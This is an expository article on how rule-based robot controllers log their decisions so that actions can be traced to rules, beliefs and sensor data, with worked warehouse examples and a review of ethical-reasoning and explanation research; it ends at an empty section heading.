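# Traceability in rule-based robot controllers, and what it contributes to compliance and accountability

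## Rule-based and learned robot controllers

A rule-based robot controller is software that selects a robot's actions using explicit condition-action rules that people have written or at least approved. A learned policy instead uses a mapping from observations to actions produced by training, usually stored as the weights of a neural network. Both can produce the same movement, but they differ in what a person can find out about it afterwards.

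Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a crate down an aisle slows as a worker comes near, and somebody asks why. If the robot has a rule-based controller and its software kept a log, an engineer can look up the rule that applied (if a person is close, drive slowly), confirm that its condition was true at that moment, and find the information that made it true, such as a detection from the front camera. If the robot uses a learned policy, the engineer can still recover the camera images and the speed command, but the steps between them are billions of multiplications involving weights, none of which is labelled "person" or "slow down". Describing those multiplications would be accurate but wouldn't help the person who asked. Researchers have methods for explaining a network's output after the fact, known as post-hoc explanation, but these explanations come from a separate procedure and can be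 wrong about the network.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argued in *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017) that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He called this idea radical. His example was an elderly person who asks her care robot "why did you just do that?" and gets an answer she can understand.

### The layers of a robot

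Engineers usually divide robot software into layers instead of writing a single program that converts sensor data into motor currents. The perception layer turns raw data into usable information, such as "person, four metres ahead". The decision layer selects a response, and the motor control layer moves the wheels or joints to carry it out.

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. According to *Robot System Architectures*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, this design disappointed because the planner was slow and delayed every later step, and because the part that drove the motors had no direct access to the sensors, so the robot reacted badly to surprises. In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture as an alternative. It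 is a stack of simple behaviours that connect sensors to actuators and run in parallel, with an arbitration mechanism to choose which of them is active. It reacted quickly but was poor at long-term planning.

The three-tiered design now in common use divides decision-making between a planner, which handles long-term goals, and an "executive" below it, with behavioural control at the bottom. The Stanford notes illustrate this with an office mail robot. The planner works out the order of deliveries and when to recharge. Given the task of taking a package to Room 009, the executive breaks it into steps: go to the end of the hallway, open the door, enter, announce the delivery, and wait. If nobody collects the package in time, the executive moves on and reports the failure to the planner. Behavioural control turns the wheels and avoids obstacles on the way.

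Written rules usually sit in the decision layer, and mostly in the executive, which according to the same notes is typically a hierarchical finite-state machine. Rules such as "if the door is locked, report failure" are poorly suited to motor control, which consists largely of feedback equations that run many times a second. Quintero and Barbera (1992) made much the same distinction at the US standards institute NIST in *A Real-Time Control System Methodology for Developing Intelligent Control Systems*. They separated the high-speed servo control of joints from the coordination of machines and subsystems, and described the applications that suited their method, mainly coordination, as typically "rule driven". Their projects included a coal-mining machine and submarine manoeuvring, so the approach is neither new nor confined to laboratories. In *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics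 Applications*, Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022) found the same separation in open-source robot projects. Developers program skills, such as moving the base to a point, at a low level, and coordinate them into a "mission" in a separate, more readable notation.

### Forms of rule-based control

That notation takes several forms. All of them contain guards, which are conditions that must be true for a rule to apply, and need a conflict resolution method for when several guards are true at once.

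A finite-state machine consists of states and transitions. Each state runs one behaviour ("drive to shelf"), and an event ("arrived", "path blocked") moves the machine to another state. Factory engineers know the idea well because a standard graphical language for programming industrial controllers is built from it. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry still prefers state machines for their simple, intuitive design. They become harder to extend as the task grows. A machine that must react to anything at any time needs transitions between nearly all its states, and whoever adds a state has to revisit them.

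Prioritised condition-action rules are simpler still. The controller reads down an ordered list and carries out the first rule whose condition is true. A foraging robot might have three rules: if it sees the resource, collect it; if it is on a trail, follow the trail; otherwise, wander. A robot that loses the trail starts wandering without making a new plan, and one that sees the resource while wandering collects it without first finding a trail. The expert systems of the 1970s used a more general version, in which the program matched all its rules against stored facts, picked one of the matching rules by some strategy, carried it out and started again.

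Behaviour trees came to robotics from computer games. The controller sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree at regular intervals, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node ticks its children in order until one succeeds. The leaves either test a condition or perform an action. Since every tick starts from the root, a branch with higher priority can interrupt a running action, for example when the battery runs low. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes the BehaviorTree.CPP library as the de facto standard in robotics. The navigation software of ROS 2, the current version of the widely used Robot Operating System, uses this library.

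The order of conditions in such a tree is itself a rule, and a designer can get it wrong. Iovino and colleagues give the example of a robot that must fetch a cube and place it at a delivery point. To place the cube, the robot must be holding it and be at the delivery point. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point without the cube. When it leaves to fetch the cube, the location check fails and the robot turns back. It repeats this indefinitely, even though each condition is sensible on its own. In their comparison, which they ran in simulation and validated on a real robot, the robot carried out the task the same way with a tree as with a state machine, but the tree was easier to maintain as the task became more complex.

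A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses actions by rules over its beliefs, desires and intentions. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning, but in software they refer to the program's main data structures, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains. Beliefs are what the program stores as true of the world (and may be false), desires are its goals, and intentions are what it is actually pursuing. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives the selection rule for a common version. The robot has a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the plan's condition follows from the current beliefs, the robot adopts that plan as an intention. Each step of the plan is either an action or a smaller intention, so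 any action can be traced back through its parent intentions to a root intention, which helps explain why the robot took it. BDI has been used less on physical machines than the other forms have. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020), which describes a project to run a mail-delivery robot this way, reports only a limited number of earlier attempts on real robots.

### Learned policies

Developers train a learned policy instead of writing rules for it. They collect examples, usually recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, and adjust a neural network's weights until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. They can also train the policy by trial and error, rewarding good results.

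The most prominent current kind of learned controller is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ consists of the camera images at time t, the instruction in ordinary language, and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The output Aₜ is a chunk of the next H actions. A large network computes only a few times a second, but the robot needs commands tens of times a second, so the robot carries out one chunk while the network computes the next. Most VLAs use only the current observation and keep no record of earlier ones.

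The scale of learned controllers makes it hopeless to answer questions about them by reading their weights. Most of the recent models in Kadam and Parsa's survey have between three and seven billion parameters. Physical Intelligence's π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and the training data for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 included 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view.

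Some designs expose a readable step. In a hierarchical VLA, one network issues a subtask in words ("pick up the cup") and another carries it out. A log of subtasks is useful, but a network also generated each subtask, and no written condition explains why it appeared. The same is true of general-purpose language models that control robots directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that in recent evaluations, frontier models could issue actions directly from a robot's observations, though their reliability varied by task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated household-robot competition. The entry's developers assigned 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that their trained VLA could not.

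### Most robots mix the two

Most real robots probably combine rule-based and learned components, most commonly learned perception with written decision rules. Hand-written conditions work poorly for recognising a person in a camera image, so engineers use a trained network for that task. They can write rules for how the robot should respond to the person, and often want to.

Autoware, a leading open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, uses behaviour trees to coordinate its pre-defined driving scenarios, as Ghzouli and colleagues note. In self-driving software generally, neural networks ordinarily detect pedestrians and cars in sensor data. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the split in more general terms. An agent's perception tends to involve "sub-symbolic" processing, meaning computation on numbers without readable labels, while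 its plans, goals and beliefs connect its actions to stated reasons. Rules can also call learned components. A behaviour tree leaf that reads "grasp the crate" may call a trained grasping policy, and the tree works the same whether the grasping is learned or programmed.

"Rule-based" therefore describes part of a robot more often than the whole. In the warehouse, the rule about slowing for people may be easy to read, while the belief that triggered it, "person close", came from a network. An engineer can trace the slowdown to the rule and then to the detection, but cannot tell from the rule why the network detected a person.

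### Transparency, traceability and their neighbours

Several terms for what a person can find out about a robot have distinct meanings, although people use them almost interchangeably. The warehouse robot can show how they differ. Suppose now that it slowed so abruptly that the crate slid off.

Transparency is how far the people concerned can find out how and why a system acts. The warehouse robot is somewhat transparent if visitors can learn from a sign that it slows for people, and more so if an investigator can obtain its logs. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard on transparency. They cite a survey in which transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, but they found no agreement on what the word means. The European Commission's expert group, for example, counts traceability as a component of transparency. To address this,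 the P7001 draft grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups, so a robot's grade can differ between them: users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

Traceability is the narrower property that someone can follow an action back to the rule and the information that produced it. For example, an engineer can trace a slowdown by finding in the log the detection of a person, the rule that slows the robot near people, and the resulting speed command. The time-stamped record that makes this possible is called the trace.

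An explanation answers somebody's question. A worker who asks why the robot braked needs to be told that it detected her two metres away, and forty lines of log wouldn't help her much. The same trace can support quite different explanations for her and for the maintenance engineer.

Justification concerns whether the action, or the rule behind it, was right. The log may prove that the rule applied, even if it was a bad rule for a robot with an unsecured load. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which deals with software engineering by AI agents, makes this point about traced records in general. It says that official definitions of traceability already tend towards justification, but that the record alone cannot show whether the reasons it is supposed to provide are good.

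Compliance is conformity with a law or standard. If a standard caps a robot's speed near people and the robot stays under the cap, it complies on that point, whether or not anyone can identify the rule that kept it there. A robot controlled by a learned policy with no trace could also comply.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), it requires identifiable actors, a way for others to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. The warehouse operator is accountable for the fallen crate if a labour inspector can summon the operator to answer for it and can impose a fine. Records support that process but do not start it.

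### Traceability at run time and in engineering

"Traceability" also has an older meaning in engineering, and people in robotics and certification can misunderstand each other for some time before noticing. The discussion above concerned a single action at run time, whereas requirements traceability is a property of the development process. It consists of documented links from a legal or safety requirement to the rule, the code and the test that implement it, which engineers can follow in both directions. The international standard on software life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks.

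For the warehouse robot, the requirement might come from a risk assessment which found that people walk in the aisles. Links connect the requirement to the rule that slows the robot near people, and connect that rule to its code and to a test in which a dummy stands in the robot's path. If a programmer later deletes the rule to speed up deliveries, the links show which requirement is no longer implemented.

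Either kind of traceability can exist without the other. A company may have thorough documents for a robot that keeps no log, so it can explain why a rule exists but not whether that rule caused a particular slowdown. Or the log may show which rule fired, to the millisecond, when nobody remembers why the rule's threshold is three metres. The published version of the transparency standard (IEEE, 2022) covers both kinds, setting out levels of transparency for how a system behaved and also addressing the transparency of the engineering process.

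In practice, the rule set's version number connects the run-time record to the requirements and tests, so the record has to include the version that was on the robot. Otherwise an investigator can find the rule in today's code, with its links to requirements and tests, and still not know whether the robot was running it on the day of the accident.

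## How an action is traced to a rule

In each decision cycle, a rule-based controller takes in sensor readings, updates its beliefs, evaluates the guards of its rules, resolves any conflict between rules whose guards are true, sends a command to the motors and writes a log entry. To trace an action, an engineer works backwards from the command to the rule, from the rule to the beliefs that made its guard true, and from those beliefs to the sensor readings.

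*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its decision-making program interprets new sensor readings as an obstacle and stores this as a belief. Since the rover must not collide with obstacles, the belief triggers a different plan, and the rover heads for waypoint C. An operator who asks why it went to C needs the readings, the belief and the plan it triggered.

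### One cycle in the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse robot has five rules, in order of priority:

| Rule | Guard | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | a person is nearer than 0.5 m | stop |
| R2 | a person is nearer than 2 m | slow to 0.3 m/s on the current path |
| R3 | the battery is under 15% | go to the charger |
| R4 | the robot has an order | go to the shelf |
| R5 | none of the above | wait |

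The controller runs ten cycles a second. In one of them, a trained detector finds a person 1.6 m away in the image from the front camera. The battery gauge reads 11%, and the robot has an order to collect. The controller stores all three as beliefs and checks its guards. R1's guard is false, because 1.6 m is more than 0.5 m, but the guards of R2, R3 and R4 are all true. The robot can't do everything these rules call for, since the charger and the shelf are in different places. The conflict resolution method is the order of the list, so R2 wins and the robot slows down. The controller then writes this entry:

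| Field | Recorded value |
| --- | --- |
| Time and cycle | 14:03:07.200, cycle 48,211 |
| Rule set | version 3.2, fixed priority, R1 highest |
| Beliefs | nearest person 1.6 m (front camera, image of 14:03:07.120); battery 11%; order 7714 |
| Guards | R1 false, R2 true, R3 true, R4 true, R5 false |
| Selected rule | R2 |
| Current path | to charger, set by R3 in cycle 45,811 |
| Command | follow current path at 0.3 m/s |

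The path has its own field because R2 sets only a speed. The robot stays on its existing path, which in this case R3 had set four minutes earlier, when the battery first fell below 15%.

With this entry, an engineer can change one belief and check the rules again in order. If the person had been 2 m away or more, R2's guard would have been false, R3 would have been selected, and the robot would have driven to the charger at its normal speed. If the person had been nearer than 0.5 m, the robot would have stopped. Only the distance to the person affected the choice in this cycle. The guards of R3 and R4 were also true, but R2 outranks both rules, so neither a full battery nor a cancelled order would have changed the choice.

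Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, define the answer to "why A and not B?" as a true statement that accounts for A, paired with a changed statement under which B would have happened. In their example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it instead of repeating the sequence of symbols for the user. The robot did this because the user's frustration level was 0.8. At 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence.

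An engineer can use the same method for an action the robot has not taken. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a nuclear inspector who asks the rover why it can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The program would run the instruction through its reasoning without moving the rover, then report what blocked the plan. This would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and the architecture was still a proposal when they published it.

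A counterfactual of this kind applies only to the choice of rule in one cycle, not to anything that happens afterward. If the warehouse robot had kept its normal speed, it would have encountered different people at different times, and the log has no record of those encounters.

### What a usable trace needs

A general-purpose recorder may record much less than the entry above. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for a robot's equivalent of the flight data recorder. Its sample record, from a two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, contains the battery level, the wheel angles and the sensor readings, followed by decision code 20 and the words "obstacle detected". Two of the sensor readings are higher than the rest, and a reader can match the words to them, but the record doesn't include the rule, its threshold or the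 rules it overrode. The draft makes both the decision field and the reason within it optional, and lets the manufacturer or operator choose what each code means.

To identify a rule reliably, an engineer needs the robot's recorded beliefs. Without them, the warehouse entry would show that R2 was selected, but not how far away the person was or which sensor detected her. The engineer couldn't recompute the guards, or distinguish a badly chosen rule from a good one that acted on a false detection. Beliefs are even more important when a controller stops checking at the first true guard, as many do. Such a controller would log nothing about R3 and R4, and the engineer would have to work out their guards from the recorded battery level and order. Raw camera images are a poor substitute for beliefs, since someone would have to run the same version of the detector on them and might not get the same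 result. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) also traces the beliefs themselves. In a simulated scene, its robot answers questions about why it picked up a green can and why it believed that a white block was below the can.

The engineer also needs to know how the controller resolves conflicts. If the log listed the true guards but not the selected rule, R2, R3 and R4 would all be candidates. The speed of 0.3 m/s happens to identify R2, but the engineer couldn't distinguish two rules that issue the same command. If the log recorded R2 but the engineer didn't know the selection method, they couldn't say which rule would have been selected without R2. A controller that selects the rule whose guard became true most recently can choose a different rule from one that takes the first rule in a list whose guard is true.

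In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) log how BDI agents select rules. Their sample trace from a small wheeled robot records that two rules were applicable, one because somebody had pressed a switch and the other because its guard is always true. It then records that the agent selected the first, which stops the program. Gwendolen, the programming language they mainly work with, selects the first applicable plan in the program text by default, but a programmer can substitute another selection function. The order of plans in the program file can therefore determine what a robot does, so somebody has to keep that file with the log.

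If a log doesn't record which version of the rule set was in use, a correct entry can look wrong. Suppose an earlier version had set R2's threshold at 1.5 m, so that a person at 1.6 m would not have slowed the robot. An engineer who checked the entry against that version would conclude that the controller had broken its own rules. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that standards can define logs that include the identity and version of the model in use. The warehouse robot's log should include these details for the person detector as well as the rules, because a new detector can change the robot's beliefs even if the rules stay the same.

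Clock errors are a less obvious problem. The camera, the controller and the recorder may each have their own clock. Somebody walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.6 m in 0.4 seconds, so if the camera's clock is wrong by that much, an investigator could match the decision with a distance of 1.0 m or 2.2 m. At 2.2 m, R2 should not have applied. The black-box draft requires the robot's own time to be recorded alongside the recorder's in case the two differ. Its sample log contains a wrong time, presumably by mistake. A "Run" command sits between records stamped 38 and 40 seconds past the minute, but has the same stamp as the "Halt" command recorded about 11 seconds before. Going by the times alone, a reader would think the robot had received both at once.

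The log must also be complete. Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainability in robotics*, express this with two functions. β takes a behaviour and returns the events that triggered it, and α takes an event and returns the facts, logged by the robot's software components, that caused it. Applying β and then α traces what the robot did to what its software recorded. They call the mapping perfect only if it returns every cause, and they expect it to fall short in practice. A robot may stall because a time limit has expired, with no logged event to explain it. An online recognition service may return a result with little record of how it was produced. To close such gaps, Luckcuck and colleagues propose routing all information through the program that makes the decisions. Components may communicate directly only if that program receives the same information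 at the same time.

Even then, engineers have to choose what to log before they know what will matter. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that logs each press of its bumper. An expert can tell from the log that the robot usually hits walls about 30 seconds apart when crossing the room, or 5 seconds apart when navigating a turn. The log omits how much resistance the bumper met, which might have helped to identify an unusual collision. The paper recommends logs that engineers can extend, though an extension helps only with later incidents. Sampling also leaves gaps. The black-box draft suggests recording wheel movements and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, and the warehouse controller makes twenty decisions in that time. Logging all of them takes storage and processing time.

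Finally, any change to the log should be detectable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that robots should keep such tamper-evident logs of perception, decisions and actuation. The black-box draft ends each record with a checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents. This catches accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, so a person who edited a record could compute a new checksum. A rule-based trace has some protection of its own because its fields have to agree. Somebody who changed 1.6 m to 2.6 m would also have to change the guard results, the selected rule, the command and the neighbouring cycles. That would stop someone editing in a hurry, but probably not someone who could write a short program to make all the changes.

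### The trace of a behaviour tree

An engineer could write the same five rules as a behaviour tree. At the top is a fallback node with five branches, ordered from left to right. Each of the first four is a sequence node with a condition and an action, and the last is just the action "wait". When the tick arrives, the first sequence fails because nobody is within 0.5 m. In the second, the condition succeeds and the action, "follow the current path at 0.3 m/s", returns "running". The fallback node then also returns "running", without ticking the other three branches.

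The trace of this tick contains only node statuses, so the reader has to infer the winning rule from the branch that is running, and its priority from the branch's position in the tree. The battery and order branches have the status "invalid" ("idle" in some systems), which means that the tick did not reach them. This is easy to misread as "failure", but the battery was low enough for R3 and that condition was not checked.

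To find out what would have happened otherwise, an engineer needs the state of the world as well as the statuses. Love and colleagues point out that the usual formal description of a behaviour tree doesn't specify which facts each node depends on. Their system saves snapshots of the tree and the state while the robot runs. It builds a causal model from the tree's structure and added knowledge about what the nodes read and change, and an engineer can use this model to answer questions about branches that never ran. An earlier method explained why a robot was doing something by naming a node higher up the tree, but it was not designed to explain why the robot didn't do something else.

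### A robot that logs its ethical reasoning

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a controller that logs most of the information in the warehouse entry, and ran it on a real robot. They added an "ethical layer" between the part that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. In their experiments, each task is a place to walk to.

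The layer has four modules. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each proposed task, assuming that the human walks in a straight line towards an object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. It scores each task on five quantities: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how far the robot must walk, and how long it would wait for the human at an interception point. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, a planner module generates three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could intercept them. A decision module then selects a task, and a recorder logs the work of the other three modules.

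The decision module is a BDI program written with a Python library called BDIPython. Its beliefs are entries in a table. Bremner and colleagues explain in a supplement that a value of 1 for the entry "danger_close" represents the belief that danger is close. A rule is a pair of functions, one for the guard and one for the action. If several rules apply, the program takes the first in the list.

For their rules the authors used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a short story of 1942. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The authors did not think these laws a viable code of ethics. They chose them because the laws are simple and well known, and turned them into an ordered comparison between two tasks:

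1. Prefer the task that keeps the human farther from danger.
2. If the tasks are comparable on that, prefer the one that takes the robot closer to the objective a human has ordered.
3. If they are still comparable, prefer the one that keeps the robot farther from danger.
4. If they are still comparable, apply one of two added rules. When the human is far from danger, prefer a longer wait at the interception point (rule 4a). When the human is close to danger, prefer a shorter walk (rule 4b).

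A longer wait leaves more room for error in the predicted paths, and a shorter walk gives the robot less opportunity to fall over.

"Comparable" is defined by a threshold. Let d(t) be the distance from danger that task t leads to, and θ the threshold. Task t₁ beats t₂ if d(t₁) > θ > d(t₂), or if both distances are below the threshold and d(t₁) > d(t₂). If both are above it, both tasks are good enough and the comparison moves to the next law. (The paper's formal definition reverses these inequalities, but its prose and experiments follow the version given here.) The threshold stops tiny changes in sensor data from altering the robot's behaviour. If the comparisons went in a circle, so that no task was best, the guard would count as false and the rule would not apply. The supplement gives an informal argument that this cannot happen, provided that no two tasks score exactly the same on any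 quantity.

An earlier version of the architecture combined all the quantities into a single score for each task and picked the task with the best score. This was efficient to compute and easy to tune, but it was abandoned because people found it hard to understand and because arbitrary numerical values create an enormous number of cases to check, which made formal verification difficult. If one task scores 0.71 and another 0.68, the log shows which won, but a reader must take the formula apart to learn whether the human's safety or the robot's convenience made the difference. In the ordered comparison, the first law on which the tasks differ determines the choice. The decision module was then checked by model checking.

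*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already proposed that a robot's black box should record the internal state of its ethical module as well as the usual operational data. Bremner and colleagues' recorder does this. In each cycle it logs, with time stamps, the positions of the robots and objects, the available tasks and their scores, all current beliefs, the rule the program executed, the result of each comparison and the task it selected.

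The experiments used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena. One robot had the ethical layer and the other stood in for a human. Two objects, a dangerous one (A) and a safe one (B), were on the far side of the arena. The ethical layer re-evaluated its choice about once a second.

| Experiment | Human stand-in | Robot's objective | What the robot did | What decided it |
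| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation | stands still | A, not ordered | went to B | A was too dangerous for the robot |
| Obedience | stands still | A, ordered | went to A | B was too far from the ordered objective |
| Save human | walks towards A | B, not ordered | intercepted at the first point, then went to B | the first two points kept the human safe, and the first was less dangerous for the robot |
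| Save human and obey | walks towards A | A, ordered | intercepted, then went to A | the human's safety outranked the order |
| Save human, with 4a and 4b | walks towards A | B, not ordered | intercepted at the second point, then went to B | the first two points were comparable on all three laws, and the second allowed a longer wait |

The first two experiments show most clearly why the log is useful. The robots, objects and starting positions were the same, but the ethical robot made opposite choices. A video would show this difference but not explain it. In one experiment, but not the other, the log records the belief that a human had given an order.

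The third experiment shows how a log can help locate an error outside the rules. The robot was supposed to meet the human head-on but reached them from the side, because the simulated walking times were wrong. The rules had been applied correctly to the resulting scores. Since the recorder keeps both the predicted scores and the actual positions, an investigator could compare the two and look for the fault in the simulation.

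The evidence is still modest. The paper reports one trial per experiment and describes it as representative of several. Four cameras tracked the robots and objects, so the robots' beliefs were far more reliable than those of a robot that has to find people in a crowded warehouse. The stand-in for the human moved at about 2 cm/s. The authors themselves reconstructed each decision from the logs, so the experiments show that the logs contain the reasons, but not that someone unfamiliar with the system could find them.

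### Guards that contain code

A guard such as "a person is nearer than 2 m" refers to a belief in the log. But BDIPython also lets programmers put any Python code in a guard, including code that calls a neural network, reads the clock or draws a random number. With such code, the log would correctly record that the guard was true and that the rule won, but not the information that made the guard true, so an engineer could trace the action to the rule but no further. Rerunning the guard to test a counterfactual might also give a different answer.

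Bremner and colleagues avoided this in their own rules. Before the robot can call the planner, the program must check whether every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger. The program does this calculation while updating its beliefs, rather than in a guard, and stores the result as a belief that new tasks are needed. The guard then looks up that belief. They note that this puts the step in the log. They also restricted the code that guards could contain when they prepared the program for model checking. The same approach would work in the warehouse. A guard can depend on something as complicated as a neural network, as long as the controller first stores the network's output as a belief.

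### Thresholds tuned on data

Suppose an optimisation program set the threshold in R2 to 1.87 m, instead of an engineer choosing 2 m, after processing a year of recordings from the aisles. Each action is as traceable as before, because the log still records R2 and the counterfactual uses 1.87 m in place of 2 m. The threshold itself is harder to explain, because its justification is now a dataset and a procedure, and the requirement links have to lead to both. If the company retunes the threshold every night, it also creates a new rule-set version each time.

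Thresholds can matter as much as rules. For their fifth experiment, Bremner and colleagues lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 m to 1 m so that the added rules could work in the small arena. In the third experiment, both of the safe interception points had been too close to danger under the 1.5 m threshold, so the third law had distinguished between them. Had that threshold stayed, rule 4a would probably never have applied. The robot's new choice therefore depended on both the new threshold and the new rule, and a reader who looked only at the list of laws would miss the threshold's effect.

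A person can still read and approve a rule that contains one tuned number. If a training program produced four thousand rules with tuned thresholds, every action would still trace back to exactly one rule, but it's doubtful that anyone could have approved the rules in more than a formal sense. Without real approval, the controller would be a learned policy written as rules.

### Actions that result from several rules

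In the warehouse cycle, R2 set the speed, and R3 had set the path four minutes earlier. A different history could have produced almost the same entry. If the battery had still been above 15% when R4 sent the robot towards the shelf, and somebody had then walked beside the robot until the battery reached 11%, the controller would have selected R2 in every cycle of that walk and never R3. The entry would contain the same beliefs about distance, battery and order, the same guards and the same selected rule, but the robot would be on its way to the shelf. Only the field for the current path would differ, because it points to the earlier cycle in which a rule set that path.

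Koeman and colleagues automate this kind of search for BDI agents. The search goes from an action back to the plan that contained it, then to the beliefs and the event that led the robot to select that plan. The event came from an earlier plan, from something the robot started with, or from something it perceived. If it came from an earlier plan, the search repeats from there. An agent may pursue several intentions at once and switch between them, so neighbouring lines in the log can belong to different intentions. Each intention therefore has a number, which the search follows back through the trace.

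The search ends when it reaches a perception, even if the robot's own earlier actions caused what it perceived. The warehouse robot's battery may be at 11% partly because R2 slowed the robot several hundred times that morning, which kept it on the floor longer. The log has an entry for each slowdown, including the rule and beliefs behind it, but it records their combined effect on the battery only as a reading of 11%, with no link to R2.

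## From a trace to an explanation

An explanation consists of the parts of a trace that answer a particular question. The warehouse robot's log entry has seven fields, but someone who asks the robot a question usually needs only one or two of them. For example, the presence of a person within 2 m explains why the robot slowed down, but not why it didn't stop.

Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) argue in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* that full disclosure can make a robot less transparent, so reading out the whole entry may not help the listener, even though it would cover both questions. They judge a message by how accurately the listener then understands the robot's abilities, intentions and constraints. A long account of the robot's inner workings may leave the listener confused about which parts mattered. The right amount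 of detail also depends on the listener. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) note in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* that developers need raw sensor readings to calibrate a robot, and cite a field study in which people without technical training neither understood nor remembered such readings.

### A method for selecting reasons

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes this selection for such agents. It works on a goal-plan tree, which sets out the agent's goals and the ways of achieving them. The leaves are actions, and the other nodes are goals. Some goals require the agent to do everything beneath them, sometimes in a fixed order. For others, the agent chooses among options, each of which may have a guard.

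In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. Suppose the agent has money, both cards are available and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Somebody asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

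The algorithm collects desires, beliefs and preferences (which Winikoff calls "valuings"). The desires are the goals above the action in the tree, except those that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options. The algorithm omits any condition that an earlier step had to bring about, such as being at the shop after going there. The preferences cover options that were available but that the agent didn't take. For the staff card, this produces six factors:

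| Factor | Type | Reason for including it | Relevant to "instead of a colleague's card"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | desire | goal above the action | no |
| A staff card was available | belief | guard of the kitchen option | no |
| Its own card was available | belief | guard of the chosen card | yes |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | ruled out office coffee | no |
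| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | preference | both cards were available | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | preference | both were available | no |

The last column applies to a contrastive question, which asks why the agent did one thing instead of another, such as "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" The algorithm drops the goals and guards that the two actions share. The agent would have had the goal of getting kitchen coffee and needed a staff card whichever card it took, so those factors can't explain the choice. The algorithm also drops the reasons for decisions made higher up the tree, such as the one between kitchen and shop, which leaves two of the six factors.

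The alternative determines how much shorter the answer becomes. If the question were "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions would diverge at the top of the tree, and by the same definitions all six factors would remain. These would include the preference for one's own card over a colleague's, which has little to do with the shop. When people ask a contrastive question without naming the alternative, the algorithm considers every action that could have replaced the actual one and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them. In the coffee example, it again keeps all six.

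To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations typically are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid alternative. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference increased as full explanations got longer. This is useful for a robot with hundreds of plans, but the experiment measured only the length of the explanations.

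### Full, contrastive or no explanation

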